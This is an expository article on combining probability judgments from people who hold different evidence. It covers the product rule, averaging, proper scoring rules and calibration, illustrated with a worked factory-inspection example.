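# Combining the probability judgments of people who hold different evidence

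## The best belief a group could form from its evidence

Opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. The problem arises wherever one decision draws on several informed people, as when a panel of climate experts reports to a government, a jury settles the facts of a case, or a patient hears different prognoses from two doctors. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, describe facing it while planning a weekend. They were unsure how to combine the forecasts of three reputable weather services, which put the chance of rain in Tel Aviv that Friday at 60, 77 and 90 per cent.

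Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish procedural grounds for pooling, on which the group's probability should represent its members fairly, from epistemic grounds, on which it should reflect the evidence. The epistemic aim has a definite target, at least when all members start with the same prior probabilities, whereas fairness leaves a lot of room for choice. The target is the probability that one careful reasoner with those priors would reach after learning everything that any member knows. This pooled-evidence probability is the benchmark for averaging, voting and every other rule.

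Groups need pooling rules because their members often can't share their evidence. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, imagines a juror who notices a suspicious smile on the defendant's face when the other jurors do not know what a suspicious smile would look like. In more ordinary cases, the evidence may be too complex to describe in the time available. Members share probabilities instead because these are easy to communicate.

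### From a prior to a report

Suppose three factory inspectors examine the same part. All three know from past production that 30 per cent of such parts are faulty, so before any test each gives a probability of 0.30 that this one is faulty. This shared starting probability is called the common prior. Each inspector then runs a separate test and sees only that test's result, which is the inspector's private evidence (many papers call it a signal). Each test flags half of all faulty parts and one in seven sound ones. Each inspector uses the result to update the prior and states a new probability, called the report.

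The updating is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.30 means odds of 3/7. How strongly a piece of evidence bears on the claim is its likelihood ratio, the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive test result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, this is the true positive rate over the false positive rate. Bayes' rule then takes a very short form:

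odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A flag has a likelihood ratio of (1/2)/(1/7) = 3.5, which raises the odds from 3/7 to 3/2, a probability of 0.6. A clean result is also evidence, because faulty parts pass less often than sound ones. Its likelihood ratio is (1/2)/(6/7) = 7/12, which lowers the odds from 3/7 to 1/4, a probability of 0.2. So every inspector reports either 0.6 or 0.2. Many authors use log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because evidence then adds instead of multiplying. In log odds, the prior is −0.85, a flag adds 1.25 and a clean result subtracts 0.54.

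### Putting all the evidence together

To pool the three results, one needs to know how they are related. Suppose the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the part is faulty, learning one inspector's result does not change the probability of another's. Plain independence would be the wrong assumption here. Any one inspector flags a quarter of all parts, but if a colleague has already flagged the part, it is more likely to be faulty, and the chance of a second flag rises to about 36 per cent. Dietrich makes the general point about jurors, whose observations correlate because each correlates with guilt. Fixing the truth of the claim removes that link, and if no other link exists, the pieces of evidence become independent.

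Under conditional independence the likelihood ratios multiply. Two flags and a clean result give 3/7 × 3.5 × 3.5 × 7/12, which is odds of about 3.06. The four possible cases are these:

| Flags in three tests | Share of all parts | Pooled odds | Pooled-evidence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 0.085 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.510 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 3.06 | 0.754 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 18.4 | 0.948 |

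After three flags the right probability is 0.948, although no inspector has reported a probability above 0.6, because each knows of only one flag. A single flag leaves the group close to its starting probability, since the two clean results nearly cancel it.

The same reports can call for different group beliefs. Dietrich asks what a group should think when every member assigns 70 per cent to a hypothesis. If they all started from 50 per cent, each has found evidence for it, and together they should go above 70. If they started from 90, each has found evidence against it, and together they should go below 70. Even when the prior is known, the right group belief can also depend on whether the members saw the same evidence, which can't be determined from their reports alone. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket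 that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads and assign 2/3 to its being two-headed. If they watched the same flip, the group should also say 2/3. If they watched separate flips of that coin, the group has seen two heads and should say 4/5.

The benchmark therefore requires the prior and the probabilities with which each piece of evidence arises, as well as the observations themselves. Arieli and colleagues use an imaginary "omniscient expert" who knows all of this, including every member's private evidence. Even this expert doesn't know the truth, because nearly 8 per cent of the parts that pass all three tests are faulty and the results don't show which ones.

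### Different evidence and different priors

So far the inspectors have disagreed only because they saw different test results. People can also disagree before they see any results. One inspector might believe that 10 per cent of the plant's parts are faulty and another that 50 per cent are, even though both have seen the same records. They have no private evidence to exchange, so pooling their evidence leaves their disagreement unchanged.

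Such people may still agree on how strongly a test result counts as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a test's error rates are known, any remaining dispute over what the result shows comes from the priors. Two flags and a clean result multiply anybody's odds by about 7.1. That takes the inspector who began at 0.10 to 0.44, one who began at 0.30 to 0.754, and the one who began at 0.50 to 0.88. All three have used all the evidence correctly, so the group has no single best belief until it picks a prior.

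Dietrich considers several ways to choose the group's prior. The group could adopt a uniform prior, which treats the hypotheses as equally likely but is rather arbitrary, or appoint someone to choose, which is undemocratic. It could also average the members' priors and then apply everyone's evidence to the result. Averaging the priors is less troublesome than averaging the final reports, because the priors all rest on the same shared information and so no one's private knowledge can get lost. But the group would still be choosing how to compromise, and evidence alone does not determine that choice.

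The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people never differ in their priors. In his view, any difference in their beliefs comes from a difference in information, if that includes everything that has ever happened to them, perhaps even before birth. Dietrich disagrees. Any two people's beliefs can be described mathematically as if they had updated from the same prior, but this is doubtful as an account of their psychology, because many experiences, such as hearing a sound for the first time, have a content that the person had no earlier beliefs about and so could not have updated on.

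There is also evidence from professional forecasters. In *Why do Forecasters Disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) compared predictions of the same year's growth and inflation made at different distances from that year. The forecasters disagreed most at the longest horizons, where private information is worth little and so should cause little disagreement. Their differences also persisted over time. Patton and Timmermann concluded that the forecasters differed in their priors or models. People with different models of the economy can also disagree about the likelihood ratio of a new inflation figure. In such cases Dietrich would have the group accept the reading of whoever observed the evidence, which is workable but adds another assumption.

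Much of the theory of pooling therefore assumes a common prior. Satopää and colleagues make this assumption and define a forecaster's information as what that person used. A forecaster who predicts elections from the economy alone counts as knowing only about the economy, even if other information was available. Their version of the benchmark pools the information members used, which may be less than what they had access to.

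### Measuring how good a probability is

Measuring how far a rule falls short of the benchmark requires a penalty for bad probabilities. Squared loss, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (p − y)², where p is the reported probability that the part is faulty, and y is 1 if it turns out faulty and 0 if it turns out sound. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An inspector who reports 0.6 for a part that proves faulty has a squared loss of 0.16 and a log loss of 0.51; if the part proves sound, the losses are 0.36 and 0.92.

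Both penalties are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected loss has to state exactly what he or she believes. For squared loss this takes one line of algebra. If the probability given one's evidence is q and one reports p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects the uncertainty that the evidence leaves open. The other term is the extra expected loss from reporting a probability other than q, and it is zero only at p = q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a general theorem that a penalty is proper exactly when, whatever information a forecaster has, the probability conditional on that information minimizes the expected loss. For the whole group's information, this means that no forecast computed from the members' evidence does better, on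 average, than the pooled-evidence probability. Another forecast can still do better in a single case by luck. If two tests flag a sound part, the inspector with the clean result, who reports 0.2, receives a smaller penalty than the group does for reporting 0.754.

The same forecast is best under every proper penalty, but the ranking of imperfect forecasts can depend on the penalty. The largest differences concern rare events. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, compare probabilities of one in ten billion and one in a hundred for a catastrophe. The two are almost the same by squared distance. If the catastrophe happens, squared loss is close to 1 for both, while log loss is about 23 for the first probability and 4.6 for the second. The choice of penalty therefore matters when people pool opinions about disasters.

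In the inspector example, someone who ignores all the tests and always reports 0.30 has an expected squared loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A single inspector reports 0.6 a quarter of the time, with an expected loss of 0.24, and 0.2 the rest of the time, with an expected loss of 0.16, for an average of 0.18. The same calculation over the four rows of the table gives about 0.139 for the pooled-evidence probability. One test therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.030, and the other two together reduce it by another 0.041. The expected log losses are 0.611 for the prior, 0.544 for a single inspector and 0.436 for the pooled evidence.

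All three forecasters are calibrated, meaning that a share p of the events to which they give probability p happens. We can therefore learn little from calibration alone about how much a forecaster knows. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) pair calibration with sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, and point out that a forecast built from historical frequencies is calibrated by construction but often not sharp. In the factory, a calibrated forecaster's expected squared loss is exactly 0.21 minus the variance of the forecasts, so the forecasts improve as they move further from 0.30 while staying calibrated.

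### Two ways to fall short

Arieli and colleagues prove that, under squared loss, the extra loss of any pooling rule compared with the omniscient expert equals the average squared distance between the rule's output and the pooled-evidence probability. That distance comes from members reporting too little, from the rule making poor use of what they reported, or from both.

Let s stand for all the members' evidence, x for their reports, f for the probability that the rule computes from x, and Y for the event in question. P(Y|s) is then the benchmark, P(Y|x) is the best probability that anyone could form from the reports alone, and E means the average over everything that could happen. The gap splits as follows:

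E[(f − P(Y|s))²] = E[(f − P(Y|x))²] + E[(P(Y|x) − P(Y|s))²]

The first term on the right is the combination loss, which a better rule could remove. The second is the reporting loss, which no rule can remove because it arises when members pass on probabilities instead of evidence.

The difference f − P(Y|s) is the sum of f − P(Y|x) and P(Y|x) − P(Y|s). Squaring it gives the two squares plus twice the product of the two differences, and nothing is left over because that product averages to zero. For any fixed set of reports, f − P(Y|x) is constant, since f and P(Y|x) depend only on the reports. The other difference averages to zero, because P(Y|x) is by definition the average of P(Y|s) over all the bodies of evidence that would have led to those reports. The product therefore averages to zero for every set of reports, and so it does overall. Frongillo and colleagues call the underlying fact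 a Pythagorean theorem, with the two errors as the sides that meet at a right angle, and they extend it to a family of penalties that includes log loss. For log loss, Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, express the reporting loss as the amount of information in the evidence that is missing from the reports.

The two coins illustrate both losses. Suppose the two forecasters are equally likely to watch one flip together or to watch separate flips. They know which, but the person who hears their reports does not. If either forecaster sees tails, that forecaster reports 0 and the coin is certainly fair. If both report 2/3, the benchmark is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 4/5 if they watched separate flips, and the listener's best estimate is 8/11, about 0.727. If the listener instead uses a crude rule and repeats the lower of the two reports, the average squared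 distance from the benchmark is 0.0056. Of this, 0.0025 is combination loss, which the listener could avoid by saying 8/11 instead of 2/3. The remaining 0.0030 is reporting loss, which the forecasters could eliminate only by saying whether they had watched the same flip.

Satopää and colleagues call P(Y|s) the oracular aggregator and P(Y|x) the revealed one, and they regard only the latter as achievable in practice. Even the revealed aggregator requires knowledge that a listener may lack. Calculating 8/11 requires knowing how often forecasters watch the same flip, and someone who has just met a panel of experts seldom knows how much their evidence overlaps. Combination loss is often due to this lack of knowledge rather than to bad arithmetic.

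The reporting loss is zero in the case of the three inspectors. A report of 0.6 can only mean a flag and a report of 0.2 can only mean a clean result, so anyone who knows the test can infer the evidence from the reports. Any loss above 0.139 in this case therefore comes from how a rule combines the reports.

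## Combining reports that rest on independent evidence

Anyone who knows the inspectors' prior and their reports of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 can calculate the pooled-evidence probability of 0.754 without knowing what the tests showed. The calculation multiplies the three reported odds and divides the result by the prior odds twice, so that the prior counts only once. It is exact whenever the members share a prior and their evidence is conditionally independent.

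### The product rule

Write o for the prior odds and o₁, o₂, …, oₙ for the odds that the n members report. Every member started from o and multiplied it by the likelihood ratio of what he or she had observed, so a listener who knows o can recover each likelihood ratio by division, as oᵢ/o. Under conditional independence the likelihood ratios multiply, which gives

pooled odds = o × (o₁/o) × (o₂/o) × … × (oₙ/o) = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / oⁿ⁻¹

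The inspectors report odds of 3/2, 3/2 and 1/4, whose product is 9/16. The prior odds are 3/7, and their square is 9/49. Dividing 9/16 by 9/49 gives 49/16, or about 3.06, which is a probability of 0.754. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, explains why the prior odds are raised to the power n − 1 when there are n reports. Each report includes the prior, so the product counts it n times, and the division removes it n − 1 times, leaving it counted once.

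The group's log odds are the prior log odds plus each member's shift from them. A fourth inspector who had run no test would still report the prior, 0.30, and so would leave the answer at 0.754. With more than two hypotheses, the group's probability for each is proportional to the product of the members' probabilities for it divided by its prior probability to the power n − 1, and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

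Versions of this rule are decades old. Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that a decision maker who consults one calibrated expert about a continuous quantity should multiply their own prior by the expert's assessment and rescale the result. Bordley (1982), in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, used axioms to derive a multiplicative formula for a group of experts. Dietrich later gave a derivation that covers evidence too complex to describe and group members with different priors.

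The need for the prior had already come up in a dispute over whether a theory of pooling was possible. Norman Dalkey had proved that no consistent method exists for turning individual probabilities into a group probability. Bordley and Wolff (1981), in *On the Aggregation of Individual Probability Estimates*, replied that Dalkey's theorem makes an unreasonable assumption, that the group's probability depends only on the members' probabilities and not on which event they are judging. The product rule does not make this assumption, because its result also depends on the prior, which differs from event to event.

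Once the prior is known, the reports contain everything needed to combine them. Suppose one inspector sees a crack on an X-ray and another hears a dull ring when tapping the part. If both observations have a likelihood ratio of 3.5, both inspectors report 0.6, and nobody can tell from the number which of them saw the crack. The reporting loss is still zero, because the pooled odds depend on each observation only through its likelihood ratio. In the earlier example of the two coins, the listener also needed to know whether the forecasters had watched the same flip, but here conditional independence rules that out.

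### Counting the prior more than once

The most common mistake is to multiply the reported odds without doing the division. For the inspectors this gives odds of 9/16, a probability of 0.36, even though two of the three tests flagged the part and one flag alone justifies 0.6. Each report already reflects the fact that most parts are sound, so the uncorrected product counts that fact three times. Three inspectors who had run no tests would all report 0.30, and multiplying their odds would lower the group's probability to 0.07 without any new evidence.

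| Flags in three tests | Product rule | Product without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.338 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0.948 | 0.771 |

The uncorrected product has an expected squared loss of about 0.186, compared with 0.139 for the product rule. A single inspector's loss is 0.18, so the group would do better to pick one inspector at random and ignore the other two. The uncorrected product's log loss is 0.604, barely better than the 0.611 from always reporting 0.30.

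Adding members doesn't correct the mistake, and here it makes it worse. Suppose ten inspectors test a faulty part and five of them flag it, which is the average number for a faulty part. The product rule gives a probability of 0.94 that the part is faulty. The uncorrected product gives 0.007, because each pair of one flag and one clean result multiplies the odds by 3/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. With enough inspectors, a group using the uncorrected product would become practically certain that faulty parts are sound.

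Counting the prior twice does less damage when there are only two reports and the evidence is stronger. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated pairs of models that each received an independent signal about a yes/no question and reported a calibrated probability. The signals were right between 55 and 95 per cent of the time, and the prior was 0.3. The product rule lowered log loss by 0.358 bits per question compared with always reporting the prior. Without the division by the prior, which counts the prior twice, the improvement was 0.302 bits, about a sixth less.

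### An axiom that only products satisfy

Dietrich and List derive the product using an axiom about new information that one member receives. The axiom, individualwise Bayesianity, requires the group probability to be the same whether the member updates on the information before the group pools everyone's reports or the group pools first and then updates the pooled probability on the information.

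Suppose the inspector with the clean result runs another independent test and this time gets a flag. That inspector's report rises from 0.2 to 0.47, and applying the product rule to the new set of reports gives odds of about 10.7. Multiplying the old pooled odds of 3.06 by the flag's likelihood ratio of 3.5 also gives about 10.7. If the two methods gave different answers, someone who controlled the information could steer the group by choosing whether to tell one member before pooling or everybody afterwards.

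Dietrich and List call a rule multiplicative if the group's probability for each possibility is proportional to P₀ × P₁ × … × Pₙ. Here P₁ to Pₙ are the members' probabilities, and P₀, called the calibrating function, is a fixed set of probabilities. They prove that if no member assigns zero to any possibility, the multiplicative rules are exactly the rules that satisfy individualwise Bayesianity.

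Multiplicative rules satisfy the axiom. Let L be the likelihoods of the new information, meaning how probable it is under each possibility. If member i updates before pooling, Pᵢ becomes proportional to PᵢL, so L enters the product once. L also enters once if the group updates after pooling.

We can show that no other rule works by starting with every member reporting a uniform distribution, for which the rule returns some distribution P₀. Suppose the first member's report then changes to P₁. We can treat this change as an update, because a person who starts from a uniform distribution and receives information with likelihoods proportional to P₁ ends up at P₁. The axiom then requires the group's probabilities to become proportional to P₀P₁. Changing the second member's report to P₂ makes them proportional to P₀P₁P₂, and after n such changes they are proportional to P₀P₁P₂⋯Pₙ.

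The theorem leaves P₀ open. To choose it, Dietrich and List consider a group in which nobody has any private evidence. Everyone reports the prior p, and the group has no reason to believe anything else, so P₀pⁿ must be proportional to p. P₀ is therefore proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, which is the division in the product rule. For the three inspectors, the calibrating function P₀ assigns 0.845 to "faulty" and 0.155 to "sound". It gives more weight to the less likely possibility to correct for the prior's being included in all three reports.

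If the reports stay the same, a higher prior lowers the group's probability because, as with the unanimous 70 per cent earlier, it means that the members' own evidence contributed less to their reports. Dietrich calculates that two members who both report 0.75 should together conclude 0.988 if the prior was 0.1, 0.9 if it was 0.5, 0.75 if it was 0.75, and 0.5 if it was 0.9.

### Upco

When the prior is 1/2, the prior odds are 1 and the division changes nothing. Two reports p and q then combine into

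pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues named this formula upco, short for the title of their 2016 paper, *Updating on the Credences of Others*. They asked how one person should respond to learning another's probability. A strict Bayesian would treat the other person's report as evidence, and so must already have a view about how likely that person is to report each number if the claim is true and if it is false. With two yes/no propositions and two colleagues who report in tenths, a person would need probabilities for more than 300,000 combinations. Easwaran and colleagues therefore offer upco as a shortcut for people with independent evidence and similar reliability, and they don't claim that it suits every case.

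The upco shortcut agrees exactly with the strict Bayesian answer if the chance of hearing a report q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. For a colleague who reports in tenths, a report of 0.9 would then have a chance of 9/55 if the claim is true and 1/55 if it is false. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, found it hard to see why anyone's reports would follow that pattern. They found more natural cases in the setting of the product rule, where the colleague started from a known prior and updated on conditionally independent evidence. If that prior was uniform, upco is right without adjustment. For any other shared prior, the listener must divide it out to avoid counting it twice.

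### A group more confident than any of its members

Many people first object to multiplying because it can make the group more confident than any of its members. Suppose every expert on a climate panel gives a probability of 0.9 that greenhouse gas concentrations will pass some threshold. If the panel then announces 0.99, it seems to be claiming knowledge that none of its members has. The objection rests on a respectable principle, which Dietrich and List call unanimity preservation: if all members hold the same opinion, the group should hold it too.

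As with the two coins, the answer depends on whether the members saw the same evidence. If they did, Dietrich and List accept the principle, and the group should say 0.9. But if each expert started from a much lower prior and moved up because of separate evidence, no expert's 0.9 reflects what the others found. With a prior of 0.5, each expert has evidence that multiplies the odds by 9. The combined evidence of two such experts justifies a probability of 0.988, and that of three justifies 0.9986.

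Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy and defend it with everyday cases. In an example they take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor calculates the dose of a drug and, allowing for a possible mistake, is 0.97 confident in the result. An equally qualified colleague does the calculation independently and is 0.96 confident in the same dose. The doctor should now be more confident than before, because a second calculation gave the same answer. Upco raises the doctor's confidence to 0.9987, whereas averaging would lower it.

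They also give a more general argument, using two spectators who each think with probability 0.8 that horse A won a race. Suppose the first spectator believes that the second is more likely to say 0.8 if A won than if A lost. Hearing the second say 0.8 is then evidence that A won, so it should raise the first spectator's probability whatever it was before, even if it was already 0.8. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny that the second spectator's report carries new evidence, which is reasonable when both spectators are looking at the same photograph of the finish.

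Pettigrew and Weisberg make the same distinction with election polls. You are 70 per cent confident that a party will win a majority, and you meet a rational person who is 80 per cent confident. If they have seen your polls and some others, you should move to 80. If their polls are entirely separate from yours, you should go above 80. With a prior of 1/2, the product rule would take you to about 90.

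### Where the prior comes from

In the factory the prior is the fault rate in past production, which anybody can look up. Many groups have no such record, and for them Dietrich proposes asking each member for two probabilities, one based only on what everyone knows and one based on everything that member knows. In the 2004 version of this proposal, members have to work out the second on their own, because if a report already reflected a colleague's opinion, that colleague's evidence would be counted twice. They can discuss the first freely, because it rests on information they all share, and may come to agree on it.

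Pettigrew and Weisberg point to other clues. People often describe how their opinion has changed when they can't explain all the evidence that changed it, as in "I used to think X, but over time I've come to think Y". Some scientific fields have a conventional prior that a listener can expect colleagues to have used.

The members can have different priors, as long as the listener knows them. An inspector who believed that 10 per cent of parts are faulty and then saw a flag would report 0.28. Dividing the reported odds of 7/18 by that inspector's prior odds of 1/9 recovers the likelihood ratio of 3.5, which the group can apply to whatever prior it adopts. Pettigrew and Weisberg use this point to argue that people need to know which priors others use, but that those priors needn't be the only rational ones. They are responding to the argument that if rationality permitted more than one response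 to a body of evidence, people couldn't rely on one another's conclusions.

The prior has to be fairly accurate, because the rule raises it to the power n − 1. If the group mistakenly took the inspectors' prior to be 0.2, it would combine their reports into 0.90, and if it took the prior to be 0.4, it would get 0.56. Dietrich notes that strong evidence can make the group's own prior unimportant, so that multiplying only the members' likelihood ratios gives a fair approximation. After three flags this gives 0.977 instead of 0.948. The approximation is much poorer after two flags and a clean result, when it gives 0.877 instead of 0.754. It also requires each member's prior to calculate the likelihood ratios. Groups that don't know the prior at all need the methods for guessing it, which are described later with the rules for unknown overlap.

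Multiplying the reports without any division makes sense for non-uniform priors in one situation, when people have independent reasons for their priors. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that this method gives the same result as multiplying the two people's priors together and then updating on all the evidence. Suppose two people are considering the chance of an entirely new kind of event, and each has a different theoretical reason for a prior away from 1/2. If their reasons are independent, each prior works like a piece of evidence, and it is right to combine them. The inspectors' priors all came from the same production records, so multiplying them would count those records more than once.

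### How the rule fails

Shared sources do the most harm. Suppose the three inspectors all read the result of one test without realizing that they share it. They all report 0.6 after a flag and 0.2 after a clean result, which the product rule combines into 0.948 and 0.078 respectively. Only 60 per cent of the parts that the group calls 95 per cent likely to be faulty are actually faulty. The group's expected squared loss is 0.221, which is worse than the 0.21 it would get by ignoring the test and reporting 0.30 every time. Shared sources usually produce this kind of overconfidence, which a group can detect by recording its forecasts and checking how often its near-certainties turn out wrong.

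Even partial overlap in the evidence can break independence. Dietrich describes a jury in which the first juror heard one witness, the second heard another, and the third heard both. He proves that if the separate items of information are conditionally independent of one another, the jurors' evidence is conditionally independent exactly when each item is known to only one juror or to all of them. Information that all the jurors have does no harm, because it belongs in the prior. But the third juror's evidence includes what each of the other two heard, so the condition fails. The jurors could fix this by telling everyone what both witnesses said. If they can't, they need one of the rules for partly shared evidence.

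Independence can also fail when members have seen completely separate data, because it depends on which question they answer. Suppose that two people know nothing about a coin's bias and consider all values equally likely. Each watches 20 different flips and sees 15 heads, so each gives a probability of 0.727 that the next flip will land heads. Multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.877, but someone who had seen all 40 flips would say 0.738. The two sets of flips both depend on the coin's bias, so they are independent given the bias but not given the result of the next flip. As Pettigrew and Weisberg explain, multiplying is exact if the two people report a probability for each possible bias, but wrong if they report only a probability for the next flip.

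The rule also makes no correction for overconfidence. Overconfident members exaggerate the likelihood ratios of their evidence, and multiplying their reports compounds the exaggerations. Tammet and colleagues simulated pairs of models with a prior of 1/2 that doubled their log odds, so that a model whose evidence justified odds of 4 to 1 reported 16 to 1. Two such reports multiply to 256 to 1, when the evidence supports 16 to 1. Multiplying the reports lost 0.118 of the 0.382 bits per question that a correct combination gained. Halving each model's log odds before adding them corrects the error, but one must first find out the size of the exaggeration. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* makes this a general criticism of a multiplicative rule that Morris had proposed to spare decision makers the work of modelling their experts. It argues that to calibrate an expert properly,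 a decision maker has to consider how the expert's assessment depends on the decision maker's own, which requires the modelling that the rule was meant to avoid.

Reports of exactly 0 or 1 are the most dangerous. A single 0 makes the group's probability 0 unless another member reports 1, in which case the formula becomes 0/0 and has no value. Tammet and colleagues note that a program that returns 1/2 in this case is using its own convention, not the rule. A report of 0 is correct if the member has seen something that could not happen if the claim were true, as when a coin that might have been two-headed lands tails. More often, the member has rounded. An inspector who rounds 0.004 to 0 changes the probability very little, but that one report then overrides any number of flags. Small probabilities therefore need more decimal places than middling ones, because the odds change by a factor of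 about ten between 0.01 and 0.001, and the product rule applies that whole factor to the group's odds.

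## What averaging keeps and what it loses

Averaging is less sensitive to errors than multiplying. Rounding one of three reports from 0.004 to 0 barely moves their average, and if all three inspectors have unknowingly read the same test, the average is exactly right. Averaging also needs no prior. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, call it by far the most popular way to combine probabilities. But when people hold separate pieces of evidence, their average understates what they jointly know, and adding more people does not fix this.

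### Linear and geometric pooling

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the group members' probabilities, using non-negative weights that sum to one. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance that the world will be rid of polio by 2030 at 20, 60 and 70 per cent. Equal weights give the group a probability of 50 per cent. If the third epidemiologist mainly studies other diseases, the group might choose weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which give 46 per cent.

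Geometric pooling multiplies instead of adding. For each possibility, the group raises every member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the group's probabilities sum to one. With equal weights, the epidemiologists' figures come to 0.438 for the end of polio and 0.458 against it, which rescale to 0.489 and 0.511. On a yes/no question this is the same as averaging log odds:

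pooled log odds = w₁ × (log odds of report 1) + … + wₙ × (log odds of report n)

The two averages are often close, but they diverge when someone is nearly certain. Reports of 0.5 and 0.001 have a linear average of 0.25 and a log-odds average of 0.03. A report of exactly 0 makes both the log-odds average and the product 0.

### What the axioms buy

Linear pooling owes much of its standing to a theorem that Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980 and McConway in 1981. The theorem concerns two properties that a group might want its pooling rule to have. One is eventwise independence, which means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. The other is unanimity preservation, which the product rule lacks. As Dietrich and List state the theorem, the linear rules are the only ones with both properties when there are more than two possibilities.

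The proof is short. Take three events A, B and C, exactly one of which will happen. Let x be the list of the members' probabilities for A, let y be the list for B, and write D_A(x) for the group's probability for A. The group's probabilities must sum to one:

D_A(x) + D_B(y) + D_C(1 − x − y) = 1

If every member gives B a probability of zero, so does the group. Setting y to zero therefore shows that D_C(1 − x) = 1 − D_A(x). The same holds with x + y in place of x, so the equation becomes D_A(x) + D_B(y) = D_A(x + y). Setting x to zero shows that D_A and D_B are the same function. This function is additive and stays between 0 and 1, so it must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, and unanimity makes the weights add up to one. The argument needs the third event because, on a yes/no question, log-odds averaging has both properties too.

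Eventwise independence makes pooling simple, because a climate panel can settle the probability of one event before it turns to the next. It also prevents manipulation through the agenda. In an example from Dietrich and List, a chair cannot change the group's probability for snow by adding hail to the list of questions. Geometric pooling lacks this protection. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both give no rain a probability of 0.5. One gives 1/6 to heavy rain and 1/3 to light rain, and the other gives the reverse. If the group pools over "rain" and "no rain", it gives no rain 0.5. If it pools over heavy, light and no rain, it gives no rain about 0.515.

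Neither unanimity preservation nor eventwise independence has anything to do with evidence. When all three inspectors report 0.6, unanimity preservation keeps the group at 0.6, although the reports should take it to 0.948. With eventwise independence, according to the theorem, the group must apply the same function to every event. A report of 0.6 therefore counts the same whether the prior was 0.3 or 0.9, and so whether the member found evidence for the claim or against it. The group also can't give members more weight on the questions they know best. Dietrich and List point out that if the weights vary from event to event, the group's probabilities may no longer add up properly. They conclude that fairness can justify linear pooling but that epistemic considerations cannot.

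Averaging can also create correlations that no member believes in. Suppose one member gives each of two events a probability of 0.2, another gives each 0.8, and both regard the events as independent. They then give the pair probabilities of 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. But the group's average for each event is 0.5, so it would give the pair 0.25 if it regarded the events as independent. Elkin and Pettigrew take this fault seriously, because someone could offer the group a set of bets that it would accept and be certain to lose on. Dietrich and List are less troubled, because geometric and multiplicative rules have the same fault, and because members may judge two events independent by accident, without any insight into what causes them.

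### Why an average is underconfident

The inspectors' two averages compare with the benchmark as follows:

| Flags in three tests | Share of all parts | Linear average | Log-odds average | Pooled-evidence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.333 | 0.312 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 14.9% | 0.467 | 0.452 | 0.754 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.948 |

The linear average of the inspectors' probabilities is not calibrated, even though each inspector is. When the average is 0.467, three quarters of the parts are faulty, and when it is 0.2, only 8 per cent are. The average is about right after a single flag, when the pooled evidence supports a probability close to the prior.

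Ranjan and Gneiting proved that this always happens. Any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, provided more than one of them has some weight. A few lines of algebra show why. Let x₁ to xₙ be the reports, w₁ to wₙ their weights and f their average, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Among the cases in which a calibrated member reports x, the event happens a share x of the time, so E[Yxᵢ] = E[xᵢ²]. Taking the weighted average over the members gives

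E[Yf] = E[Σ wᵢxᵢ²] = E[f²] + E[Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − f)²]

The second step splits a mean of squares into the square of the mean plus a variance. If f were calibrated, E[Yf] would equal E[f²], with no variance term. That term is the members' average squared disagreement, and it is zero only if they always report the same number.

The algebra also shows the direction of the error. Because the extra term is positive, the straight line that best predicts Y from f has a slope greater than 1. The slope is 1 plus the disagreement divided by the variance of f. For the inspectors, the disagreement is 0.0171 and the variance is 0.0129, so the slope is about 7/3, and the best linear prediction is more than twice as far from 0.30 as their average is.

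*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's maximum temperature. Averaging tends to widen such forecasts. If the forecasters each make ideal use of their own information and sometimes differ, no linear formula that gives each of them positive weight can be the best possible way to combine their forecasts. This widening helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow, which Gneiting and Ranjan suggest is part of why averaging has worked well in practice.

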